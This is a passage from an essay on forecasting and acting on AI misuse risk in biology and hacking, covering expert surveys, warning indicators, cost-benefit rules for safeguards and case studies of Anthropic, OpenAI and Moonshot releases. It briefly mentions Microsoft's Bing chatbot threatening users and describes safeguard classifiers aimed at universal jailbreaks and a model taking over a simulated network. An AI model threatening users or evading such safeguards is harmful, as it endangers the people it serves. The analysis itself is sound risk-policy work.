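| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The experts thought that safeguards and screening together would remove about nine-tenths of the risk AI added in the influenza scenario, but nobody had tested these measures on this scale. The safeguards included keeping the most advanced models' weights private, which would require many companies and governments to agree.

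Oddly, a high test score worried the experts slightly more than AI that enabled half of non-experts to make a virus. Perhaps they took the score as a sign of broader ability, or people cannot reliably distinguish between probabilities this small.

Unlike the risk estimates, the study's forecasts of when AI would match the virologists can be checked. Most participants expected this after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did it by April 2025, months after the survey, so the typical forecast was at least five years too late. The experts had raised their risk estimate to 1.5% on the condition that AI matched the virologists, and it already had when the study came out.

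Experts underestimated AI on a written test, but in a later survey they overestimated how well beginners would do in the laboratory with its help. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of the largest laboratory trial of novices before they were known. In the group with AI, 5.2% finished the core tasks. The median superforecaster had predicted 16%, and the median virologist 40%. The virologists' inaccuracy may be partly due to chance, since there were only 17 of them.

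The same 77 people estimated the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, this time including accidents and outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion. Their median was 0.3%, although AI had by then passed the virology test. If the earlier experts' conditional forecast had accurately predicted what such people would later believe, the median should have been closer to 1.5%. The panels and definitions differed, but the gap is a reason to be wary of forecasts of how high the risk will be once AI has a given capability.

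After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimates of the risk, 30 did not change them and nine raised them. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked what the risk would be if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median answer was 0.7%. The forecasters did not expect such a result soon. They predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial.

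The answers behind these medians varied widely. In the first round, the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. With a spread this wide, the method of combining answers can affect the result more than the evidence does. If two people say 0.1% and a third says 5%, the median is 0.1% and the average is 1.7%. In the second round, the answers to some questions were much closer together, but the participants had seen each other's forecasts as well as the results, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

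Accuracy in predicting the trial's result did not settle the argument about risk either. The 15 people who predicted it best gave a median risk estimate of 0.18% in the first round, lower than the panel's 0.3% but well within its range. The surveys are useful mainly because they identify observations that would change experts' minds. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does this too. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza.

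### Choosing indicators in advance

Cold War analysts kept lists of steps an enemy might take before going to war. Cynthia Grabo, who spent much of her career on these lists, called each such step an indicator, and evidence that the enemy had taken it an indication. Analysts wrote the lists in quiet periods, using the enemy's doctrine, its past behaviour and their own reasoning about what any army must do before it attacks. When a crisis came, they could compare events with the list. Writing the list early also makes unwelcome evidence harder to explain away. Grabo warned against merely counting indications, because one rare step that takes major resources can be stronger evidence of a coming attack than a dozen routine ones.

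Proctor argues that warning analysts should think more about possibilities than probabilities, instead of following the usual habit of reporting the most likely outcome. This is good advice for writing a list of indicators, because the list will not cover a threat that nobody has imagined. Probabilities become useful when the analyst decides how much weight to give each indicator.

An indicator's weight is how much more often it would appear if the threat were growing than if it were not:

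weight if seen = chance of seeing it if the threat is growing ÷ chance of seeing it otherwise

If an analyst looks for an indicator and does not find it, its absence also has a weight, calculated from the chances of not seeing it. The analyst multiplies the starting odds by the weights to get the new odds.

The list below uses invented probabilities and concerns the claim that AI is becoming useful in practice to people who want to make a biological weapon.

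| Kind of evidence | Indicator | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Weight if seen | Weight if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model tests | Novices in a new laboratory trial succeed at least twice as often with AI | 50% | 10% | 5 | 0.56 |
| Actor interest | A company finds users who plainly want a weapon and keep trying after refusals | 60% | 30% | 2 | 0.57 |
| Tools in circulation | A downloadable model matches the best restricted model of a year earlier in biology | 80% | 40% | 2 | 0.33 |
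| Near misses | Police stop someone who had used AI and had begun laboratory work | 20% | 2% | 10 | 0.82 |

Suppose the evaluator starts with a probability of 10%, or odds of one to nine. A company then reports determined users and a downloadable model catches up, each of which doubles the odds. Police find no near miss, which multiplies the odds by 0.82. Nobody has run the laboratory trial, so it leaves the odds unchanged. The probability rises to about 27%. If the evaluator mistakenly recorded the missing trial as an indicator that had not appeared, the probability would be 17%. If someone ran the trial and novices did twice as well with AI, it would be 64%.

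A list of warning indicators needs to record whether each one was seen, looked for and not seen, or not looked for. It should also state who will look, how often, and what result will count as seeing the indicator. In 1993, police took samples near Aum Shinrikyo's building but left them untested. A careful list would have recorded those samples as a possible near miss that someone still had to check.

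A year without arrests lowers the estimated risk very little. The absence of a capable downloadable model would be much more reassuring, because such a model would be easy to detect.

Multiplying the weights exaggerates the change when indicators are linked, as when a better downloadable model attracts more determined users. The categories also need regular revision. Once AI had beaten the virologists, later wins on the same test added almost no information, and a harder test had to replace it.

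Specialists already track some of these indicators. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) reviews new AI tools for biology, including a protein-design program released as open-source software in December 2025 that is about ten times faster than its predecessor. Its experts described the period as one of continued refinement, with no fundamental change. A scan like this can provide the information for the row on tools, but companies and police would have to provide it for the rows on interest and near misses.

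### An early warning from March 2025

Anthropic's post *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (March 2025) is an early example of a company reporting indicators before it had seen serious harm. The post described "early warning" signs in hacking and biology, but Anthropic judged that its models did not yet substantially increase the risk to national security.

In less than a year, Claude went from solving under a quarter of a set of hacking challenges designed for high-school students to solving nearly all of them. On a harder set, its success rate rose from about 5% to about a third. It could not yet break into a realistic network of about 50 computers by itself, but with tools built by security researchers, it could carry out an attack similar to a known theft of personal data from a credit agency.

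In biology, Claude had overtaken expert virologists on a troubleshooting test. Novices using it wrote somewhat better plans in a small trial, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Anthropic expected its models to need stronger safeguards soon, and in May it released Claude Opus 4 with them.

The hacking warning came true within six months, when Anthropic caught a Chinese state-sponsored group that had built software to link the stages of an attack, much as the researchers' tools did. The network test with outside tools was therefore probably the most useful indicator in the March post, although the model's failure without those tools might have looked reassuring.

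The biological warning is still unresolved. Models kept improving on tests, but the 2025 laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices, and the suspicious research that Anthropic reported in September 2026 may have been legitimate.

Anthropic's post gave no probabilities or dates for misuse, so nobody can score it. If Anthropic had put a 60% chance on someone detecting a largely AI-run hacking campaign within a year, the forecast's Brier score would have been 0.16. A similar forecast for biological misuse would have let readers check whether the company judged both dangers equally well or was right only about the one that was easier to see.

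## Deciding to act before misuse is observed

A company that puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1% still has to decide whether that is high enough to act on. That depends on how bad the catastrophe would be, how much of the harm the company could prevent, and what it would have to give up to do so.

### The decision rule

A company that wants the lowest total of costs and losses, on average, should act when

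probability × loss × share of loss prevented > cost of acting

Suppose safeguards on a model would cost $50 million a year, an attack using the model would do $20 billion of damage, and the safeguards would prevent half of that damage on average. The safeguards are then worth their cost if the yearly chance of an attack is above 0.5%, which is $50 million divided by the preventable $10 billion. At a 0.2% chance, they would save an expected $20 million, which is less than they cost. At a 1% chance, they would save an expected $100 million, so an evaluator who is 99% sure that there will be no attack this year can still have good reason to act.

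The threshold depends on the other inputs. If attackers could switch to a similar model that anyone can download, the safeguards might prevent only 5% of the loss, and the threshold would rise to 5%. Marginal risk therefore matters to the decision even when the danger is real. The cost of acting includes computing, salaries, and the value of the work that scientists and programmers cannot do when a filter wrongly blocks them. The company may never hear about this lost work.

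A company pays the full cost of safeguards but would bear only part of the loss from misuse. If lawsuits and lost customers would cost it 5% of the damage, safeguards would be worth buying for the company only if the probability of that damage were above 10%. They would be worth buying for society at any probability above 0.5%, and this gap is an argument for regulation or for making developers liable.

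When experts disagree, averaging their estimates fits the rule better than taking the median, because expected loss rises in proportion to probability. But one badly mistaken pessimist could raise the average enough to trigger expensive precautions, so it helps to ask for the reasons behind an extreme estimate first. The experts do not always need to agree, since estimates ranging from 1% to 10% would all support acting.

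### When waiting brings information

The obvious objection to acting on a 1% chance of an attack is that better evidence may be coming. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model's dangerous capability is usable, and a 5% yearly chance of an attack if it is. The overall chance of an attack is then 1% a year. In six months, a laboratory trial will settle whether the capability is usable. The other figures are as before, and the costs and risks are spread evenly over the year.

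| Policy | Expected net saving over the year |
|---|---|
| Safeguards all year, whatever the trial finds | $50 million |
| No safeguards until the trial ends, then only if the capability is usable | $45 million |
| Safeguards now, removed if the capability is not usable | $70 million |

The trial is worth $20 million because it lets the company drop safeguards it doesn't need. But leaving the model unprotected until the trial ends is the worst of the three policies. If the chance that the capability is usable were 5% instead of 20%, the yearly risk would fall below the threshold, to 0.25%, and waiting would be best. As long as a company can add and remove safeguards freely, it can reapply the rule whenever the evidence changes.

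Waiting becomes more attractive when the money is hard to recover. If the company had to pay the full $50 million upfront, whether it started before or after the trial, it should act before the trial only if the yearly risk were above about 0.83%. Waiting only helps if it produces information, and a few more months without reported misuse may produce very little.

### When a release cannot be undone

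A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot undo the release. Suppose a model would bring its users $1 billion in benefits, including $100 million in the first six months. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance the model has a capability that would eventually cause $10 billion of harm, including $500 million in the first six months. Six months of testing would show whether it has that capability.

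| Policy | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | $500 million |
| Test for six months, then publish the weights if the model is safe | $855 million |
| Offer the model on the company's own servers now, and withdraw it if testing finds the capability | $930 million |

Publishing immediately has an expected benefit twice its expected harm, but it gives up the chance to use the test result, which is worth $355 million here. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the same argument in 1974 about building on wild land, which nobody can fully restore if it later turns out to be more valuable untouched.

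A company that keeps the model on its own servers can release it first and finish testing later if early misuse would do limited damage. But withdrawing the model may not fully reverse the release, because a competitor may have trained a copy on its answers or someone may have stolen the weights. Delaying release does less good if another developer is about to publish an equally capable model.

### Acting because nobody could rule out the danger

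Anthropic's policy for managing severe risks set capability thresholds for its models. It required stronger protections for any model that reached a threshold or that the company had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below one. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model needed the stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It applied them anyway, and said it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

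Anthropic wrote in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that it could "no longer confidently rule out" that its model would help people with basic scientific training develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its written trials suggested a danger, but an earlier laboratory trial with only eight people had found no benefit from AI. Anthropic called the scenario low-probability and high-impact, and acknowledged that its staff disagreed about how large the risk was and whether anyone could meaningfully estimate it.

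The protections were fairly narrow. Separate AI classifiers check users' requests and Claude's answers as they appear, and block certain help with those weapons. Their main targets are universal jailbreaks, which get around the safeguards repeatedly and so could let someone get help with a whole project. Anthropic did not try to stop people from learning isolated facts such as the chemical formula of sarin. It also introduced more than 100 security controls, mainly to keep non-state groups from stealing the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave its systems, so that copying a file as large as the weights would take a long time.

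"We cannot rule it out" is a weak reason for action by itself, because nobody can rule out a one-in-a-million risk either. The decision rule shows how sure a company must be that a capability is not usable before it can go without safeguards. In the example above, a usable capability brings a 5% yearly chance of attack, so the risk stays under 0.5% only if evaluators are more than 90% sure that the capability is not usable. Test results that leave them 80% sure would justify safeguards, but results that leave them 99% sure would not. Anthropic published no such probabilities, so outsiders cannot tell how close its decision was to the threshold.

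OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web, run code and work through long tasks. OpenAI classified a model's biology capability as "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could do this but would treat the launch as High as a precaution. According to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, this was the first time OpenAI had done so.

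OpenAI's test scores were only a lower bound on what the model could do, but they might also have overstated its reasoning ability, because the model could look up answers online. The possible overstatement matters less for judging misuse, since an attacker does not care whether a correct answer came from reasoning or from a search.

The safeguards included refusing requests that might help someone make a biological weapon and flagging suspicious ones for experts to review. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. NTI's *Risky Business* recommends the decision as an example for other developers.

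The largest laboratory trial later found no clear benefit to novices from models of that generation, including Opus 4. This does not show that either company was wrong to act, because the trial could not rule out a doubling of the success rate and neither company had its results when it decided. The findings are a good reason to review the safeguards on those models, but newer models had replaced them by the time the results came out. In August 2026, OpenAI was treating new versions of its GPT-5.6 models as High in both biology and cybersecurity. A precaution that a company adopts for one model can easily become permanent in this way, without anyone deciding whether the first model needed it.

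### A head start for defenders

Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview, announced on April 7, 2026. Because of the model's hacking ability, the company offered it only to selected organizations, to use in securing their software. The programme, called Project Glasswing, provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, calls this kind of restricted release differential access, which aims to give defenders a capability before attackers get it.

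The case for restricting the model depended on how much better it was than models already on sale, and most outsiders could not test this. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who suspected the company of "planting seeds in the hype garden". Others pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several tests, and that no catastrophe had followed its release.

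In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* It treated finding a software flaw and writing an exploit for it as separate skills. It combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval, 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

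Epoch AI also explained that some people had seen no difference between the two models because they had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, or had used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* supports Epoch AI's conclusion. The Institute found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. In one simulation, Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts, and no other model had done it even once.

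The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Twenty-one major organizations reported 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing had also paid for far more searching, and with the same budget an older model might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the practical advance in finding flaws was uncertain, and probably consisted mostly of fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

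Epoch AI's review supports the view that the danger was more than hype, but a seven-month lead also limits what restricting access can achieve. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in downloadable models had made the argument over access irrelevant. Restricting a model prevents almost no misuse once attackers can download an equally good one.

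The months before attackers get a comparable model can still be valuable if defenders use them well. A flaw that a company fixes in May is no use to an attacker who gets such a model in November, so some of the benefit outlasts the restriction. But the restriction also kept the model from everyone outside the programme, including smaller organizations that could have used it to find flaws in their own systems.

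Anthropic replaced this all-or-nothing choice on June 9, when it put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale. Safeguards send some requests to a weaker model, so most customers can use the new model for ordinary work. The company could change its approach within two months because it had kept control of the weights.

### Removing an ability before release

The Chinese company Moonshot did not have that option with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026, because it planned to let anyone download the weights. It therefore tried to weaken the model's hacking ability during training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that this ability had grown steadily during training. The company traced the growth to security material in its general training data and to security tasks the model practised on. It removed both and kept ordinary programming tasks.

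Moonshot then tested the resulting model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to write an exploit that would let an attacker run any program on the target. Constantin (2026) reports the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
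|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further, perhaps on the kind of material Moonshot took out. Moonshot's test did not measure how much of the lost ability this would restore.

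Moonshot defended the release by comparing its model with others. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot ranked K3.1 Pro below closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that downloadable models help organizations secure old software that receives little attention.

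The scores give this marginal-risk argument some support. The full version would have been the strongest open model on Moonshot's test, while the released one scored below a model that attackers could already use. But AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) shows how high that standard had become. K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, although neither model completed the hardest one. Anthropic had introduced Mythos 5 in June as the successor to Mythos Preview. K3.1 Pro's weights came out about five months later, within the four-to-seven-month gap that AISI had estimated in July.

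Moonshot's principle sets no upper limit on capability. If every open developer stays a few months behind the best closed model, each release adds little to what attackers can do, but attackers' total capability still rises as fast as the closed models improve. A developer worried about that total would need a fixed limit, such as a share of solved exploit tasks that no downloadable model should exceed until defenders can patch much faster.

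### How much evidence to require

All four decisions were voluntary. People disagree more about whether governments should require such precautions before anyone has seen the harm. In 2024 several members of Congress opposed a California bill on AI safety because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed the bill, also called for an approach based on evidence.

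In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that too high a standard of evidence favours inaction, because the available evidence is not a fair sample of the dangers. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and a long run of success can hide the risk of a rare failure. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for years.

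Critics of early regulation want proof of marginal risk first. Martin Casado, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand what risks AI adds to those of other computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues were more moderate, asking for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most things people can) because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate.

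Casper and colleagues answer that forecasts of future marginal risk will always be somewhat speculative, so a government that waits to understand it may wait forever. They also find the milestones that Bommasani and colleagues propose too vague for anyone to know when researchers have met them, and complain that five of that paper's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties do not make the paper's argument wrong.

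The critics can reply that governments have acted on frightening forecasts before and been badly mistaken. Requiring proof of marginal risk also doesn't mean waiting until someone is harmed, because a controlled trial can provide the proof before anyone misuses the model. The requirement is therefore reasonable where such trials are possible and someone pays for them, but much less reasonable where they can't be run, as with expert teams working on new pathogens.

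A government that refuses to estimate a risk still has to decide whether to act, and that decision depends on how likely it thinks the harm is. With the costs in the first example, doing nothing makes sense only if the yearly risk is below 0.5%, so a government that does nothing is assuming the risk is that low, even if it never states a figure. Narayanan and Kapoor are right, though, that a made-up figure can look more authoritative than it should. Giving a range of plausible figures is more honest, and it shows whether the decision depends on which of them is correct.

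The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) describes the evidence dilemma without taking a side. In cybersecurity, real attacks have now provided some of the missing evidence. Fox points out in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the report's 2025 edition discussed AI cyberattacks largely as hypothetical, while the 2026 edition could describe real ones. Waiting for real attacks would be a terrible way to settle the question about pandemics.

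Casper and colleagues propose a partial solution by distinguishing two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a release. Process regulation governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to register large models, let outsiders assess the risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. They argue that a lack of evidence can justify postponing a ban but is a reason to adopt reporting rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

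One objection to reporting rules is that they would burden developers. Supporters reply that the leading companies have already promised to do the most expensive parts. This reply is less convincing for small developers, which have made fewer promises and have fewer staff to write reports. Another objection is that reporting rules lead to bans. Supporters reply that this would happen only if the reports persuaded policymakers that a ban was necessary.

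Low cost is not enough to justify a rule either. A reporting requirement that cost $1 million and directly prevented 1% of a $20 billion loss would have the same 0.5% threshold as the $50 million safeguards. It would be valuable mainly for improving later decisions. In the earlier example, finding out whether the capability was usable was worth $20 million, so a $1 million rule that produced the answer would easily pay for itself, provided that someone read the reports.

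The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bommasani and colleagues also call for a registry, testing and incident reports, although they do not specify what regulators should do to get them. They also set a higher standard for committal policies, which fits the decision rule that a more burdensome measure needs a higher probability of harm. The two sides still disagree mainly about whether governments should force companies to produce the evidence, and how much harm to risk while it accumulates.

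### Planning for wrong predictions

Richard Danzig, who led the study of Aum Shinrikyo, proposes a different response to uncertainty in *Driving in the Dark* (2011), an essay on American defence planning. He argues that long-range predictions about security will keep failing however much planners improve them, so planners should still predict but also prepare to be wrong. He recommends shortening the time between deciding on a programme and completing it, postponing decisions that can wait, and choosing equipment that people can adapt to unexpected uses. He also recommends building more things for short-term use and pursuing several approaches at once.

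For an AI company, this means paying in advance to be able to act quickly. Suppose a company could spend $5 million designing safeguards ahead of time, and could then switch them on within one month of discovering a usable capability instead of six. If the yearly chance of an attack is 5% and the preventable loss is $10 billion, five extra months of protection reduce the expected loss by about $208 million, or about $188 million after the cost of running the safeguards. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance that the company will need the safeguards is more than about 2.7%.

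Anthropic did something similar before Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing the protections while its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet need them, because it expected later models to come closer to the threshold. Danzig's advice also favours safeguards that work against several threats. A system that can quickly add new blocks to a hosted model is useful whether the next danger is a pathogen, a cyberattack or something unforeseen.

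The advice is harder to follow when a model's weights can be downloaded, because the developer cannot adapt its safeguards after release. Preparation then has to take other forms, such as faster software repairs, better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and larger stocks of protective equipment. These measures would also help against attackers who never used AI, so they would be useful even if forecasts of a particular model's abilities were wrong.

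### Thresholds set in advance and case-by-case judgement

A company can write down in advance which test results will trigger safeguards, or it can decide about each model when it sees the results. A threshold set in advance is harder to explain away, because the people who write it do not yet know which product it will delay or how much money the delay will cost. An advance threshold also gives engineers a target date for safeguards and lets outsiders check whether the company kept its word.

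The main weakness of rules written in advance is that their writers have to predict which dangers will matter. According to Anthropic's May 2025 description of its policy, the misuse provisions concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company with only those provisions would have had little guidance on a sudden improvement in hacking. Judging the case by itself let Anthropic design an unusual programme for an unusual model. But outsiders cannot know whether it would restrict the next such model, especially if a competitor had already released one.

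Written thresholds also leave more to judgement than they seem to. Someone has to decide what counts as "meaningfully" helping a novice, and what to do when tests are inconclusive. Anthropic's policy answered the second question in advance by requiring the stronger protections unless the company had shown that a model was well below the threshold, whereas OpenAI presented its precaution with ChatGPT Agent as a choice. A default is more useful than a choice when test results are inconclusive, because that is when people under pressure to launch can most easily persuade themselves that the evidence is too weak to justify the precautions.

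A threshold can also discourage a company from looking for dangerous capabilities. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's written note about a hazard may later help someone sue them. If a bad test result triggers expensive duties, a company has a similar reason to test less thoroughly. A policy can counter this by setting how much testing a model must receive and treating a missing test like a worrying result.

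A company can combine the two methods by using the threshold as the default and requiring written reasons for any departure from it. It might decide to add safeguards unless its evaluators are at least 90% sure that a capability is unusable. If executives then wanted to launch without safeguards when the evaluators were only 80% sure, they would have to record which input they disputed, such as the chance of an attack or the share of the loss that safeguards would prevent. If they wanted to restrict a model that had crossed no threshold, they would have to record what the policy did not cover, so that the next version could include it.
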